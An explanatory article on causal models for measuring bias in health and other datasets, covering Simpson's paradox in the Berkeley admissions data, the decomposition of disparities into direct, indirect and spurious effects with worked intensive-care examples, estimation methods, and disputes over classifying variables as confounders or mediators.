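# Causal models for detecting and measuring bias in health datasets

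## Why does a difference between groups not settle whether data are biased?

Causal models of bias are statistical tools for working out why two groups of people fare differently in a dataset. In hospital records, for example, one group may die more often or receive fewer diagnoses than another. The characteristic that separates the groups, such as race, ethnicity or sex, is called the protected attribute, a term from anti-discrimination law. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is called the disparity. If 17% of Black patients and 15% of White patients in a unit die, the disparity in deaths, Black minus White, is two percentage points.

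Whether that two-point difference amounts to bias depends on its cause. Staff may have treated Black patients worse. Black patients may have arrived sicker, after years of poorer housing and missed care. Or they may have been older, in which case race has little to do with the difference. Any of these could produce the same difference, but a hospital would respond differently to each.

Bias in a dataset also differs from bias in a model, a program that learns from the dataset to make predictions. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain that data collected from an unfair world usually reflect its unfairness, and an algorithm trained on those data may then reproduce or amplify it. In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua propose separating the two biases by measuring the effect of the protected attribute on past human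 decisions and on the algorithm's predictions, then comparing the results. That comparison requires a measure of the bias already in the records, which the difference between groups alone does not provide.

### Berkeley, 1973

The standard demonstration comes from university admissions. In the autumn of 1973 the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, ruled on 12,763 applicants to 101 departments. It admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women, according to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. The statistician Peter Bickel and two co-authors investigated, and reported in 1975 that the gap all but disappeared once they compared men and women who had applied to the same department. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, print the figures for the six largest:

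| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

The overall admission rate was 15 points higher for men than for women. Yet women had the higher rate in four of the six departments, and in department A they led by 20 points. Men did better overall because just over half of them applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7% of the women. Freedman and colleagues calculated that if both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, the overall rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

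Simpson's paradox also occurs in health data. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) compares the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in China, as of February 2020, with early figures from Italy. Italy's rate was lower in every age group but higher overall, because most Italian cases were people aged 60 and over, while most Chinese cases were people aged 30 to 59. The paper also mentions a similar reversal in the United States, where non-Hispanic White patients had the highest fatality rate overall but a lower rate than other ethnic groups in nearly every age band. The overall rates alone would suggest that the disease was deadliest for White patients.

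The finer breakdown is not always the true one, even for Berkeley. Comparing applicants within departments clears the university only if department choice is an innocent explanation, which is a moral question. Bickel and his co-authors did not think the wider process was innocent. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues (2018) argue in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that one can still judge the outcome unfair because of whatever steered women to those departments. If some departments had frightened women off with a record of ill treatment, the table could look exactly the same.

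*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a "resolving variable" as one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Someone has to judge which variables qualify, because no statistical test can identify them. In a hospital, a likely candidate is often how ill patients are on arrival. If Black patients arrive at an intensive care unit sicker, that can fairly explain a difference between groups when we are judging the unit, but not when we are judging the health system that sent them there.

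There is also a technical difficulty, which William Kruskal, another statistician, raised with Bickel at the time. If something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, affected both the choice of department and the chance of admission, then men and women who applied to the same department may differ in state of residence, and comparing them no longer isolates the effect of sex. Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the six departments while allowing for a hidden cause of this kind. For each department, they calculate the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, calculate the same share for women, and keep the larger. They do the same for applicants who applied there and were rejected. If the two numbers add up to more than 1, no hidden cause of department and admission can account for the figures, and sex must have directly affected the decision. In a million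 draws from the range of values compatible with the data, the sum never exceeded 1, and they conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these records.

The test was almost certain to give this result because women and men spread their applications so widely across departments. Even if department C had admitted every man and refused every woman, it would have scored only about 0.44. The result therefore does not show that admissions were unbiased. We can learn little about bias from sex, department and decision alone if other factors may also have played a part.

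### A causal model of four variables

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For example, a graph of hospital records might include race, age, severity of illness on arrival, and death. Arrows run from race, age and severity to death, and another runs from race to severity, by way of housing, work and access to care. Race and age are correlated in the data because one group is older on average, but race doesn't cause age, so no arrow joins them. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow rules out an influence, while including one only allows for an influence that may turn out to be zero.

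In this graph, age is a confounder, meaning that it is associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it, and also affects the outcome. Severity is a mediator because race affects severity, which affects death. Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on the graph. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) gives the example of a patient's treatment, which confounds the link between severity and survival if treatment influences severity, and mediates it if severity influences treatment.

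A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, with unobserved causes as inputs. In an example with invented numbers, let X be 1 for patients from a minority group and 0 for the majority, Z be 1 for older patients, W be 1 for the severely ill and Y be 1 for those who die. The two groups are the same size.

- Z is 1 for 60% of the majority group and 40% of the minority group.
- W is 1 if U₁ is below 0.2 + 0.2X.
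- Y is 1 if U₂ is below 0.05 + 0.2Z + 0.2W.

U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each patient, that represent everything unrecorded. Age would normally affect severity too, but this example leaves that out to keep the arithmetic short. Race does not appear in the last equation, so staff treat equally ill patients of the same age alike, whatever their race.

In the majority group, the death rate is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 21%. In the minority group, it is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4, which is also 21%, so an auditor who compared only the overall rates would find no disparity. Among patients of the same age, however, the death rate is 4 percentage points higher for minority patients. This difference doesn't appear in the overall rates because the minority group is younger. Among patients of the same age and severity, the difference is zero.

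Both adjusted figures are correct, but they measure different things. Adjusting for age, the confounder, removes a difference that race did not cause and leaves the whole effect of race on death. Adjusting for severity, the mediator, removes the part of race's effect that passes through severity, which in this hospital is the whole effect. The remaining difference, zero, measures whether staff treat equally sick people alike. It does not prove that race has no effect on who dies, because the adjustment removed the harm that occurs through severity.

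The model also gives exact meanings to two kinds of "what if". An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Setting X to 1 for everybody gives a death rate of 23%, and setting it to 0 gives 19%. Both differ from the 21% observed in each group because the groups differ in age, and setting X does not change anyone's age. A counterfactual applies the same operation to a person we already know something about. For example, if an older minority patient arrived severely ill and died, her U₁ must have been below 0.4 and her U₂ below 0.45. If we keep those limits, set X to 0 and run the equations again, half the time she would not have been severely ill, and in that half she would have had a 4/9 chance of living. The probability that she would have died anyway is therefore 7/9, or 78%, compared with a death rate of 29% for older patients in general when X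 is set to 0.

Philosophers and statisticians dispute whether it makes sense to "set" a person's race at all. A more immediate problem is that the analyst does not know the causal model's equations. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that one can almost never recover counterfactual quantities from observed data alone. The analyst has to make assumptions, typically in the form of a graph, and defend them.

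### Why group metrics cannot tell the mechanisms apart

Much of the literature on fairness in machine learning uses criteria that need only the recorded data, in an attempt to avoid such assumptions. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so a model that picks patients for extra care should pick the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires equal error rates, so the model should flag the same share of each group among patients who fall ill, and the same share of each group among those who stay well. Carey and Wu say these measures are popular because they are easy to calculate and enforce.

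Different mechanisms can produce the same difference between groups. Plečko and Bareinboim write Berkeley admissions as a structural causal model in which the disparity, the admission rate for men minus the rate for women, equals α + λβ. α is the direct influence of sex on admission, λ is how much sex shifts the choice of department, and β is how much department shifts the chance of admission. If α is 0, λ is 0.2 and β is 0.7, the disparity is 14 percentage points, close to what the six departments show, and the admissions committees caused none of it. If α is 0.14 and λ is 0, the disparity is also 14 points, but the committees caused all of it. A larger sample would make the estimate of the disparity more precise, but the disparity alone would still not show which mechanism produced it.

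A more sophisticated metric doesn't settle the question either. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalized odds, shows the limits of that criterion with two hypothetical scenarios, which can be illustrated by a bank scoring loan applicants. In the first, an applicant's financial record reflects whether they will repay, and the most accurate score combines that record with the applicant's group, or with a stand-in for group such as the language spoken at home, which is profiling. In the second, group affects income, income alone determines repayment, and the most accurate score is income. With suitable numbers, the joint distribution of group, repayment and most accurate score is identical in both scenarios. Any test that uses only those three variables must therefore give the same result for a bank that profiles applicants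 as for one that uses only their income.

Kilbertus and colleagues proved a general version of this. Even when the analyst also has the other features and has already decided which variables are resolving, no criterion computed from observed data can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor discriminates. Their proof depends on influences that cancel each other exactly, which one might object is unlikely, but they reply that people who design predictors produce such cancellations on purpose. The objection has more force for a dataset that nobody has tuned, and there conditional comparisons like those at Berkeley can be informative, provided that the graph is right.

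### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has long made a roughly similar distinction between kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute itself in a decision, and a claimant may argue that a similarly situated person outside the group would have been treated differently. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Employers can defend such a practice as a business necessity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected a company's high school diploma requirement, which kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs, because the company had not shown that the jobs required a diploma. In a causal graph, the diploma lies between race and job, just as department choice lies between sex and admission in the Berkeley example, but the court did not accept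 it as a legitimate reason for the difference between groups.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, link disparate treatment to the direct effect, the part of a disparity that passes through none of the recorded mediators. They link disparate impact to the indirect effect, which runs through mediators, and the spurious effect, which comes from confounders. They illustrate the spurious effect with a firm that hires purely on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The firm has every applicant's religion on file but ignores it when hiring. Its staff still differ in religion from the applicants it rejects, even though every measure of religion's direct or indirect causal effect on hiring is zero.

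The correspondence is loose. A court that accepts a business necessity defense allows some indirect effects and rejects others that otherwise look the same. And according to Binkyte and colleagues, the "but-for" test common in discrimination cases, whether the person would have fared differently without the protected characteristic, covers both direct and indirect effects.

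## How is a disparity split into direct, indirect and spurious effects?

The standard method starts from a causal graph called the standard fairness model. An analyst sorts every variable in the dataset into one of four boxes: the protected attribute X, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome Y. Arrows run from X to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. The earlier hospital graph had one variable in each box, but Z and W can each hold many.

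A dashed line with an arrowhead at each end joins X and Z, which means that they are associated for reasons outside the data. Plečko and Bareinboim justify this line with the example of redlining, in which lenders reject applicants from certain districts and so disproportionately reject minorities. The line lets an analyst record that race and district are linked without explaining the housing history that linked them.

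Sorting variables into groups takes less knowledge than drawing a full graph, because it doesn't require specifying the arrows within a group. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that any two graphs with the same grouping yield the same direct, indirect and spurious effects. Two doctors who disagree about whether kidney disease led to heart failure or the reverse can still use the method if they agree that both are mediators.

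### Where the method came from

In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how to divide one variable's influence on another among the paths between them, by multiplying the coefficients along each path in a graph. His method, path analysis, requires linear equations, in which each unit of a cause adds a fixed amount to its effect. In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined direct and indirect effects for equations of any form.

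Pearl's definitions divide only the causal effect of X on Y. That is enough for a randomised drug trial, where the treated and untreated groups are otherwise alike, but part of a disparity in hospital records may come from confounders. In 2018, Zhang and Bareinboim therefore added a spurious effect, and measured the direct and indirect effects within one group rather than across the whole population. They proved that the three effects together account for the whole disparity, whatever form the equations take, and named this result the causal explanation formula. The name "standard fairness model" also comes from their paper.

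The 2018 paper required confounders to be common causes of the protected attribute and the outcome. *Causal Fairness Analysis* relaxed this requirement with the dashed line, and supplied estimation methods and a software package, faircause. The version Plečko and Bareinboim published in 2024 also divides the indirect and spurious effects among individual variables.

### Three formulas

From here on, x₁ stands for the majority group and x₀ for the minority, the reverse of the coding in the earlier hospital example. The disparity is the majority's death rate minus the minority's. P(y | x₁, z, w) is the probability of death among majority patients with confounders z and mediators w, and Σ sums over every combination of values.

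A group's death rate has three ingredients: how old its patients are, how ill they are at each age, and how likely they are to die at each age and severity. For the minority, the rate is

Σ P(y | x₀, z, w) · P(w | x₀, z) · P(z | x₀).

The method replaces these ingredients with the majority's, one at a time. Each effect is the change in the death rate from one replacement.

**Direct effect.** Give minority patients the majority's risk of death at each age and severity, and leave their ages and severity alone:

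Σ [P(y | x₁, z, w) − P(y | x₀, z, w)] · P(w | x₀, z) · P(z | x₀)

**Indirect effect.** Keep the majority's risks, and now also give minority patients the severity that majority patients of the same age have:

Σ P(y | x₁, z, w) · [P(w | x₁, z) − P(w | x₀, z)] · P(z | x₀)

**Spurious effect.** Finally, replace the minority's ages with the majority's:

Σ P(y | x₁, z) · [P(z | x₁) − P(z | x₀)]

The last formula has no w because P(y | x₁, z) is the majority's death rate at a given age, with patients of every severity counted together.

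The minority's actual death rate is A. Switching the risks to the majority's changes this rate to B, switching severity as well changes it to C, and switching ages too changes it to D. Every ingredient is then the majority's, so D is the majority's actual death rate. The direct effect is B − A, the indirect effect is C − B and the spurious effect is D − C. B and C cancel when the three effects are added, so the sum is D − A, which is the disparity.

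A and D come from the records, while B and C are hypothetical. If the graph is right, C is the death rate minority patients would have had at their present ages if they had been members of the majority. C − A is therefore the total causal effect for minority patients.

The equation in the original papers has two minus signs because Zhang and Bareinboim measure the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction. The formulas above already account for this difference.

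### A worked example

Suppose 60% of an intensive care unit's majority patients are old, compared with 30% of its minority patients. Among majority patients, 20% of the young and 40% of the old are severely ill. Among minority patients, 40% of the young and 60% of the old are. Each patient's risk of death is 2%, plus 8 percentage points if old, 20 if severely ill and 1 if in the majority.

These numbers define four kinds of patient. The table lists each kind's risk of death in each group and its share of that group. It also includes a hypothetical group with the minority's ages and the majority's severity at each age.

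| Patients | Risk, minority | Risk, majority | Share of minority | Share of hypothetical group | Share of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, not severely ill | 2% | 3% | 42% | 56% | 32% |
| Young, severely ill | 22% | 23% | 28% | 14% | 8% |
| Old, not severely ill | 10% | 11% | 12% | 18% | 36% |
| Old, severely ill | 30% | 31% | 18% | 12% | 24% |

Multiplying each share by its risk and adding the results gives the death rates:

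- Minority: 0.42 × 2 + 0.28 × 22 + 0.12 × 10 + 0.18 × 30 = 13.6%.
- Minority with the majority's risks: 0.42 × 3 + 0.28 × 23 + 0.12 × 11 + 0.18 × 31 = 14.6%.
- Minority with the majority's risks and severity: 0.56 × 3 + 0.14 × 23 + 0.18 × 11 + 0.12 × 31 = 10.6%.
- Majority: 0.32 × 3 + 0.08 × 23 + 0.36 × 11 + 0.24 × 31 = 14.2%.

The direct effect is 14.6 − 13.6, or +1.0 points. The indirect effect is 10.6 − 14.6, or −4.0 points, and the spurious effect is 14.2 − 10.6, or +3.6 points. The three effects add up to the disparity (majority minus minority) of 0.6 points.

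The spurious effect can be checked with its own formula. The majority's death rate is 7% among the young and 19% among the old. Compared with the minority, the majority's share of young patients is 30 percentage points lower and its share of old patients is 30 points higher, so the spurious effect is 7 × (−0.3) + 19 × 0.3 = 3.6 percentage points.

As in the earlier hospital example, the two groups have nearly equal death rates overall only because majority patients are older. At the same age, the death rate is 3 percentage points higher for minority patients (10% against 7% among the young, and 22% against 19% among the old). Arriving much sicker raises their death rate by 4 points, but at the same age and severity their rate is 1 point lower than that of majority patients.

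The example is linear because each cause adds a fixed number of points, and Zhang and Bareinboim show that a shortcut much like Wright's works in linear cases. The direct effect is the 1 point that being in the majority adds to the risk of death. Majority patients are 20 points less likely to be severely ill at each age, and severe illness adds 20 points to the risk of death, so the indirect effect is −0.2 × 20 = −4.0 points. The share of old patients is 30 points higher in the majority. Old age adds 8 points to the risk of death directly, and another 4 because old patients are 20 points more likely to be severely ill, so the spurious effect is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points.

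A third of the spurious effect, 1.2 points, thus passes through severity. It still counts as spurious because it comes from the age difference between the groups, which race did not cause. The indirect effect includes only differences in severity between patients of the same age.

### What the analyst has to assume

The direct, indirect and spurious effects add up to the total disparity by arithmetic, even if the analyst sorted the variables into confounders and mediators at random. The sum is therefore no evidence that the causal interpretation is right. That interpretation depends on assumptions about how the data were generated.

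One assumption is that every variable is in the correct box. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, by Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), unintentionally shows how much the results depend on this. It presents software that automates the decomposition and reports two trials on the Adult dataset, an extract from the US census. The outcome is having an income of $50,000 or less, and the disparity is the rate for women minus the rate for men.

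In the first analysis, education is the confounder and weekly working hours are the mediator. The direct effect accounts for about 16 of the roughly 19 points of disparity. In the second analysis, the confounders are native country and "relationship", a variable for the person's place in the household, and the mediators are working hours and occupation. The disparity is about 17 points, almost all of it spurious, and the direct effect is −0.5 points. Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second analysis that there is no substantial discrimination.

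That conclusion is hard to accept. The values of "relationship" include "husband" and "wife", so for many people the variable does little more than record their sex again. Treating it as a confounder assumes that sex has no influence on it, and moves nearly the whole disparity into the spurious effect. When Plečko and Bareinboim analysed the salaries of US government employees in 2018, they instead treated marital status, family status and education as mediators. Men earned $14,000 a year more than women. The direct effect was about $10,000 and the indirect effect about $5,100, with a small spurious effect in the other direction.

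The method also assumes no unmeasured confounding between the boxes, apart from whatever links X to Z. For example, frailty could make patients both more severely ill and more likely to die at a given severity. If the records do not include frailty, the formulas cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one, but they still give the correct spurious effect and total causal effect.

Finally, the groups must overlap, meaning that each kind of patient has to exist in both, an assumption statisticians call positivity. The direct effect compares minority patients with majority patients of the same age and severity. If the unit has never treated a severely ill young majority patient, P(y | x₁, z, w) has no value for that combination, and any estimate of it is an extrapolation. "Relationship" violates positivity badly, since the dataset lists almost no women as husbands to compare with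 the men.

### Why the direction of comparison matters

In the worked example, the order of the replacements makes no difference because severe illness adds the same 20 points to everyone's risk. Suppose instead that it adds 20 points for minority patients but 10 for majority patients, perhaps because staff respond faster to majority patients. Suppose also that the extra point for the majority disappears. Group and severity now interact, so the effect of one depends on the other.

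The minority's death rate is still 13.6%. Giving minority patients the majority's risks lowers it to 9.0%, a direct effect of −4.6 points. Giving them the majority's severity as well lowers it to 7.0%, an indirect effect of −2.0 points. If the analyst changes severity first, the rate falls to 9.6% and then to 7.0%, so the indirect effect is −4.0 points and the direct effect is −2.6, with the same total of −6.6.

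The two answers differ by 2 points. This excess mortality arises because minority patients are more often severely ill and also fare worse when they are. Removing either cause would eliminate it, so no calculation can show which one is responsible. Plečko and Bareinboim propose averaging the two orders, which here gives −3.6 direct and −3.0 indirect. This avoids an arbitrary choice between the orders, but the average is itself a convention. A hospital planning reforms would learn more from the separate figures: equal treatment alone would lower the minority's death rate by 4.6 points, and equal severity alone would lower it by 4.0.

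The measured direct effect can also depend on which group the analyst averages over. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical firm that favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half of all applicants are young, so the direct effect across the whole population is zero. The women who apply are younger on average, so the direct effect among them is 3.6 points in favour of men.

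A direct effect of zero therefore does not prove that the protected attribute played no part in the decisions, although a non-zero effect does prove that it played some part, if the assumptions hold and the result is not due to sampling error. When the test finds no overall effect, Plečko and Bareinboim recommend repeating it at each value of the confounders. The choice of population also limits comparisons between studies. The formulas above average over minority patients, while the software by Berarducci and colleagues averages over everyone, so the two can give different results for the same records.

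### Splitting the effects by variable

A single indirect effect may be too coarse to act on. Minority patients might arrive sicker because of diabetes, late referral or both, and the two causes would need different remedies. The law may also treat variables differently. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who allows a program that predicts reoffending to use a defendant's age but not their sex, although both are confounders in an analysis of race.

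To divide the indirect effect among the mediators, the analyst must change them one at a time, in causal order. If diabetes causes kidney disease, for example, diabetes changes first. In the second analysis of the Adult data, the indirect effect was only about 1 point, and Berarducci and colleagues attributed 0.8 points to occupation and 0.3 to working hours.

If neither mediator causes the other, the analyst can change either one first, and the order may affect how much of the indirect effect is attributed to each. Suppose only patients who are both severely ill and referred late face an extra 20-point risk of death. In the minority, 40% are severely ill and 80% are referred late. In the majority, the figures are 20% and 40%. Severity and late referral are independent in both groups. The extra risk adds 6.4 points to the minority's death rate and 1.6 to the majority's, so the indirect effect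 is −4.8 points. If severity changes first, it accounts for −3.2 points and late referral for −1.6. If late referral changes first, the figures are reversed.

Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order of mediators makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of one another among people with the same protected attribute and confounders. Medical conditions rarely meet either requirement, because they tend to occur together and two serious illnesses can raise a patient's risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

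The analyst divides the spurious effect differently, by adjusting for one confounder, then for that one and a second, and so on. Each confounder is credited with the change in the adjusted disparity when it is added. Suppose that the majority is older and more rural, and that rural patients tend to be old. If the analyst adjusts for age first, age is credited with the part of the disparity that age and rural residence both explain, and residence only with what is left. Adjusting for residence first shifts the credit towards residence. Berarducci and colleagues found no counterpart to their result on mediators, because the calculation proceeds in sequence. A ranking of confounders by importance is therefore of little use unless the analyst gives the order of adjustment and a reason for it.

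### Estimating the effects from real records

With four kinds of patient, an analyst can estimate every probability by counting. Real records might have dozens of diagnoses and laboratory values, in which case almost every combination occurs in only one patient. The analyst then has to estimate the probabilities with statistical models, which may be wrong.

Doubly robust estimation reduces that danger by using two models, only one of which has to be right. Plečko and Bareinboim describe it for averages over the whole population. The same idea can estimate the 10.6% in the worked example, the death rate that minority patients would have had as members of the majority:

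1. Using majority patients only, fit a model that predicts death from age.
2. Using all patients, fit a second model that predicts from age which group a patient belongs to.
3. Apply the death model to every minority patient and average the predictions.
4. Apply the death model to the majority patients too, and record how far each prediction misses what actually happened.
5. Use the group model to weight the majority patients so that their ages match the minority's. Average the weighted errors and add the result to the average from step 3.

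Suppose the death model is poor and predicts 14.2% for everyone. Step 3 then gives 14.2%, which is 3.6 points too high. The true rates for majority patients are 7% among the young and 19% among the old, so the true rate minus the prediction averages −7.2 points for the young and +4.8 for the old. If the group model is right, the weights turn the majority's age mix into 70% young and 30% old. The weighted average error is then 0.7 × (−7.2) + 0.3 × 4.8 = −3.6 points, and adding it to 14.2% gives the correct answer of 10.6%.

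Suppose the death model is right and the group model is wrong. Step 3 alone gives 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 19, or 10.6%. The death model's errors average zero at every age, so they still average zero when the weights are wrong. If both models are wrong, the result isn't guaranteed to be correct.

In both models, the analyst handles age and severity the same way to calculate the example's 14.6%, the death rate the minority would have with the majority's risks. Averages over the whole population are harder to calculate because the analyst must also model how severity would change if group changed. An early version of the estimator required the full probability distribution of the mediators, which is very hard to estimate when there are many of them. Plečko and Bareinboim use a later version that predicts group membership from the confounders and mediators instead.

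Step 5 is also where poor overlap causes problems. If the group model gives some majority patients a 1% chance of being in the majority, each gets a weight of 99, and a few of them can determine the result.

Flexible machine learning models can fit the patients they are trained on too closely, which makes their errors on those patients look too small. To avoid this, the analyst uses cross-fitting, which means dividing the patients into, say, five parts, fitting the models on four, calculating predictions and errors for the fifth, and repeating until each part has been held out once. To find the margin of error, Plečko and Bareinboim use the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the patients. If the resulting 95% range for an effect excludes zero, they treat it as evidence that the effect exists.

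### Counterfactual fairness and variance decomposition

The best-known causal alternative is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and three co-authors proposed in 2017. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and everything about them that group membership affects had changed too. This criterion applies to individuals, while the decomposition describes averages over groups.

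One of Plečko and Bareinboim's objections to the criterion is that it considers the total causal effect, so opposite effects can cancel. In their example, women at a company do their jobs better than men, by an amount worth one unit of pay, but a biased executive pays men one unit more for the same performance. Every woman earns exactly what she would have earned as a man, so the company meets the criterion. The decomposition would find a direct effect in men's favour and an equal indirect effect in women's favour.

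The criterion also leaves out spurious effects. Kusner and his co-authors argued that analysts should treat a cause of the protected attribute, such as the race of a person's mother, as protected too if it matters. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that the link between race and address or age often has no recorded cause that analysts could treat as protected.

Their most serious objection is that an analyst cannot tell from records whether the criterion holds, even with a correct graph. In the pay example, one could suppose that any man who outperforms most men would also have outperformed most women had he been a woman, or that he would have underperformed most women. Nobody can observe the same person as both a man and a woman, and if performance varies symmetrically around each group's average, the two assumptions produce identical data. Yet every man would have earned the same as a woman under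 the first assumption, and almost none would have under the second. Kusner and his co-authors accept that the analyst has to supply the full equations, which requires far more than sorting variables into four groups.

However, the objection applies to any claim about an individual, including claims made in court. The decomposition avoids it by estimating group averages, which is easier. For example, it can estimate that the death rate among minority patients would have been 3 percentage points lower had they been members of the majority, but it can't identify which of them would have lived.

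*Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (2025), by Lin Yu and colleagues, presents a method for comparing many hospitals at once. It splits the variance in the care that patients receive, whereas the standard fairness model splits the difference between two averages. The components include differences between hospitals, differences between social groups, and the tendency of some groups to end up at particular hospitals. A regional health authority could use the method to find out whether inequality arises within its hospitals or from unequal access to the good ones. But variance has no direction, so a large component shows that care is uneven but not which group receives worse care.

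## Is a health variable a confounder or a mediator?

The intensive care example treated severity of illness as a mediator, on the assumption that race affects how ill patients are when they arrive. An analyst who rejected that assumption would treat both severity and age as confounders, while another might treat both as mediators. The table shows the results of each approach on the same records, in percentage points, as the majority's death rate minus the minority's.

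| Confounders | Mediators | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total causal effect | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Severity | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.6 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| Age, severity | None | +1.0 | 0 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| None | Age, severity | +1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

An analyst who treats severity as a mediator concludes that belonging to the minority raises a patient's risk of death by 3 points on average. If the analyst treats severity as a confounder instead, belonging to the minority seems to lower the risk by 1 point. If the analyst assumes there are no confounders, the whole disparity counts as an effect of race, and belonging to the minority again seems to lower the risk.

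The direct effect is the same in every row. It compares patients who are alike in every recorded variable, and averages over the minority's actual mix of ages and severities, so it doesn't matter which box a variable is in. Sorting decides whether everything else counts as an effect of race. (Formulas that average over the whole population, like those in the software by Berarducci and colleagues, don't have this guarantee, and their direct effect can change too.)

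The records cannot show which row is right, because race and severity would correlate whether an arrow ran from race to severity or a dashed line joined them. Berarducci and colleagues currently ask the user to sort the variables, and suggest that a later version could learn to tell mediators from confounders automatically. An algorithm could not learn this from the data in this example, because all three sortings fit perfectly. The evidence has to come from what we already know about how people become ill.

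### Chronic illness in two recent studies

Two recent papers apply the standard fairness model to hospital data but sort similar variables differently. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) studies deaths in intensive care in Australia and in a Boston hospital. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard procedure for training prediction models on health records and checking them for bias. Its way of sorting variables is meant to work for any disease, so that analysts don't need an expert to draw a new graph each time.

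| Variable | Plečko and colleagues | Kashyap and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Confounder | Confounder |
| Neighbourhood wealth | Confounder (Australia only) | Not included |
| Number of medical visits a year | Not included | Confounder |
| Illnesses known before the visit | Mediator | Confounder |
| Other clinical data, such as new diagnoses and test results | Mediator | Mediator |

The important disagreement is over illnesses that patients already had. Plečko and colleagues assume that race, through living conditions, can affect whether people develop diabetes or heart disease. If these illnesses then make minority patients more likely to die, the deaths count towards the total causal effect. Under the rule Kashyap and colleagues propose, the same deaths would count as spurious. This choice is the difference between the first two rows of the earlier table, where it turned 3 points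 of harm into 1 point of benefit.

Kashyap and colleagues apply the rule only to datasets in which each entry is a visit or a hospital stay, as in intensive care. In their four case studies, which predict heart attack, lupus, type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia, each entry is a person. There they treat earlier diagnoses as mediators, as part of the clinical history, and the only confounders are visit frequency and either race or gender. A patient's diabetes would therefore change from a mediator to a confounder if someone reorganised the database by hospital stay, even though its cause would be the same.

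The rule is also hard to reconcile with Kashyap and colleagues' own account of health inequality. They reject another method because most clinical variables could be consequences of the protected attribute, which a confounder by definition is not. The number of visits could also be such a consequence. They use it as a stand-in for unrecorded social conditions, including access to care and trust in doctors, but they also say that unequal access and trust lead groups to use healthcare differently. If race affects access and access affects visits, then visits are a mediator. Sick people also see doctors more often, so treating visits as a confounder would require an arrow from illness, a mediator, to a confounder, and the standard fairness model has no such arrow.

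A better argument for treating existing illness as a confounder defines X as the race that hospital staff perceive, rather than everything that has happened to a person because of race. X can then affect patients only after they arrive, so it cannot have caused any earlier illness, and its total causal effect would measure only what the hospital did. This is a reasonable way to judge a hospital, but an analyst who uses it has to say so, because the result excludes the harm that made patients ill before they arrived.

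Researchers can call an effect spurious without excusing it. In their schizophrenia study, Kashyap and colleagues make reducing the spurious effect a secondary goal because that effect may come from unequal use of healthcare.

Plečko and colleagues have a similar difficulty with age. They class it as a confounder because race does not determine when someone was born. But their data record age on admission to intensive care, and they think minority patients are younger mainly because of chronic illness and poor access to primary care. So race may well affect how old people are when they first need intensive care.

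Treating age as a mediator would not solve this. In the earlier table, doing so changed the total causal effect from −3.0 to +0.6, because the minority's younger age then counted in its favor. That is perverse if the group's members reach intensive care young because they fell ill young. The underlying problem is selection bias. The dataset contains only people who became sick enough to be admitted, and race may affect who becomes that sick.

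Whether neighbourhood wealth is a confounder or a mediator depends on when it is measured. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, because history had already linked the two. By adulthood, race may have affected schooling, work and housing, so socioeconomic position is more plausibly a mediator. Plečko and colleagues use the patient's current postcode. Treating neighbourhood wealth as a confounder excludes from the total causal effect any deaths that occur because Indigenous Australians have fewer chances to live in wealthy areas.

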